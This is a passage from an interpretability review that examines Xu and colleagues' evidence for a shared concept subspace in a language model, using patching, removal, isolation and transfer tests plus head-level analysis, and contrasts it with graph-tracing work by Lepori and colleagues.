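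They looked for a subspace at the last position that the middle and late layers share. For each layer $\ell$, let $X_\ell$ hold the activations for many concepts. Their method finds a projection $W_\ell$ for every layer and one common set of coordinates $G$ that minimise

$$\sum_\ell \lVert G - X_\ell W_\ell\rVert^2$$

with the columns of $G$ at right angles and of length one. They then ran four tests, each with random subspaces of the same size for comparison:

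1. **Patching.** They corrupted part of the prompt and restored only the subspace from a normal run. This recovered up to 91% of the lost log-probability when the descriptions in the examples were corrupted, 88% for the words in the examples and 98% for the query.
2. **Removal.** Deleting the subspace at one layer reduced the log-probability of the right word by more than 1 at the most sensitive layers, which means cutting its probability to less than about 37% of its previous value. Performance did not collapse, so other routes can supply some of the information.
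3. **Isolation.** Keeping only the subspace preserved nearly normal performance at most layers, except the last few.
4. **Transfer.** They took the difference between two concepts in one prompt, rotated it to fit a prompt with other examples, and added it there. This moved the prediction from one concept to the other almost as well as a difference taken from the second prompt itself.

The first three tests show that the subspace carries information the model needs, but that information could be just the identity of the answer. The transfer test gives stronger evidence about how the concepts are arranged, because Xu and colleagues fitted the rotation on one set of concepts and tested it on others. The rotation could work on the others only if the relations between concepts were similar in both prompts. No one has run an equivalent test for graph tracing. Even that test would not show whether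 the model computes anything from the distances between concepts, since a consistent code for each word would also transfer.

Xu and colleagues also looked for the heads that build the subspace. They corrupted the prompt as before, then restored the output of one head at a time. When the examples were corrupted, restoring heads in layers 17 to 40 helped most. These layers are just before and around the point where the subspace becomes effective. Up to about layer 38, these heads attended mainly to the examples, and they wrote more strongly into the subspace than other heads did. The heads that mattered for the query were mostly in later layers, and those in the final two layers seemed to turn the result into a word.

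This fits an account in which earlier heads build the subspace and later layers use it. But as with function-vector heads, success in a damaged run does not show that a normal run depends on the head. Xu and colleagues did not ablate the heads and check whether the subspace disappeared. To test both halves of the account, one could ablate the heads in layers 17 to 40, with random heads from the same layers as a control, and then restore only the subspace. If the account is right, accuracy should fall after the ablation and largely recover when the subspace is restored.

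Xu and colleagues' results do not conflict with those of Lepori and colleagues, because the tasks differ. Xu and colleagues' model had already learned the concepts in training, and it used the subspace for the same task that had produced it. Lepori and colleagues' models had to learn an arbitrary arrangement from the prompt and then apply it to a new question. Model size may also matter, since the effects in Xu and colleagues' experiments were weaker in smaller models, and most work on graph tracing has used models with 14 billion parameters or fewer.
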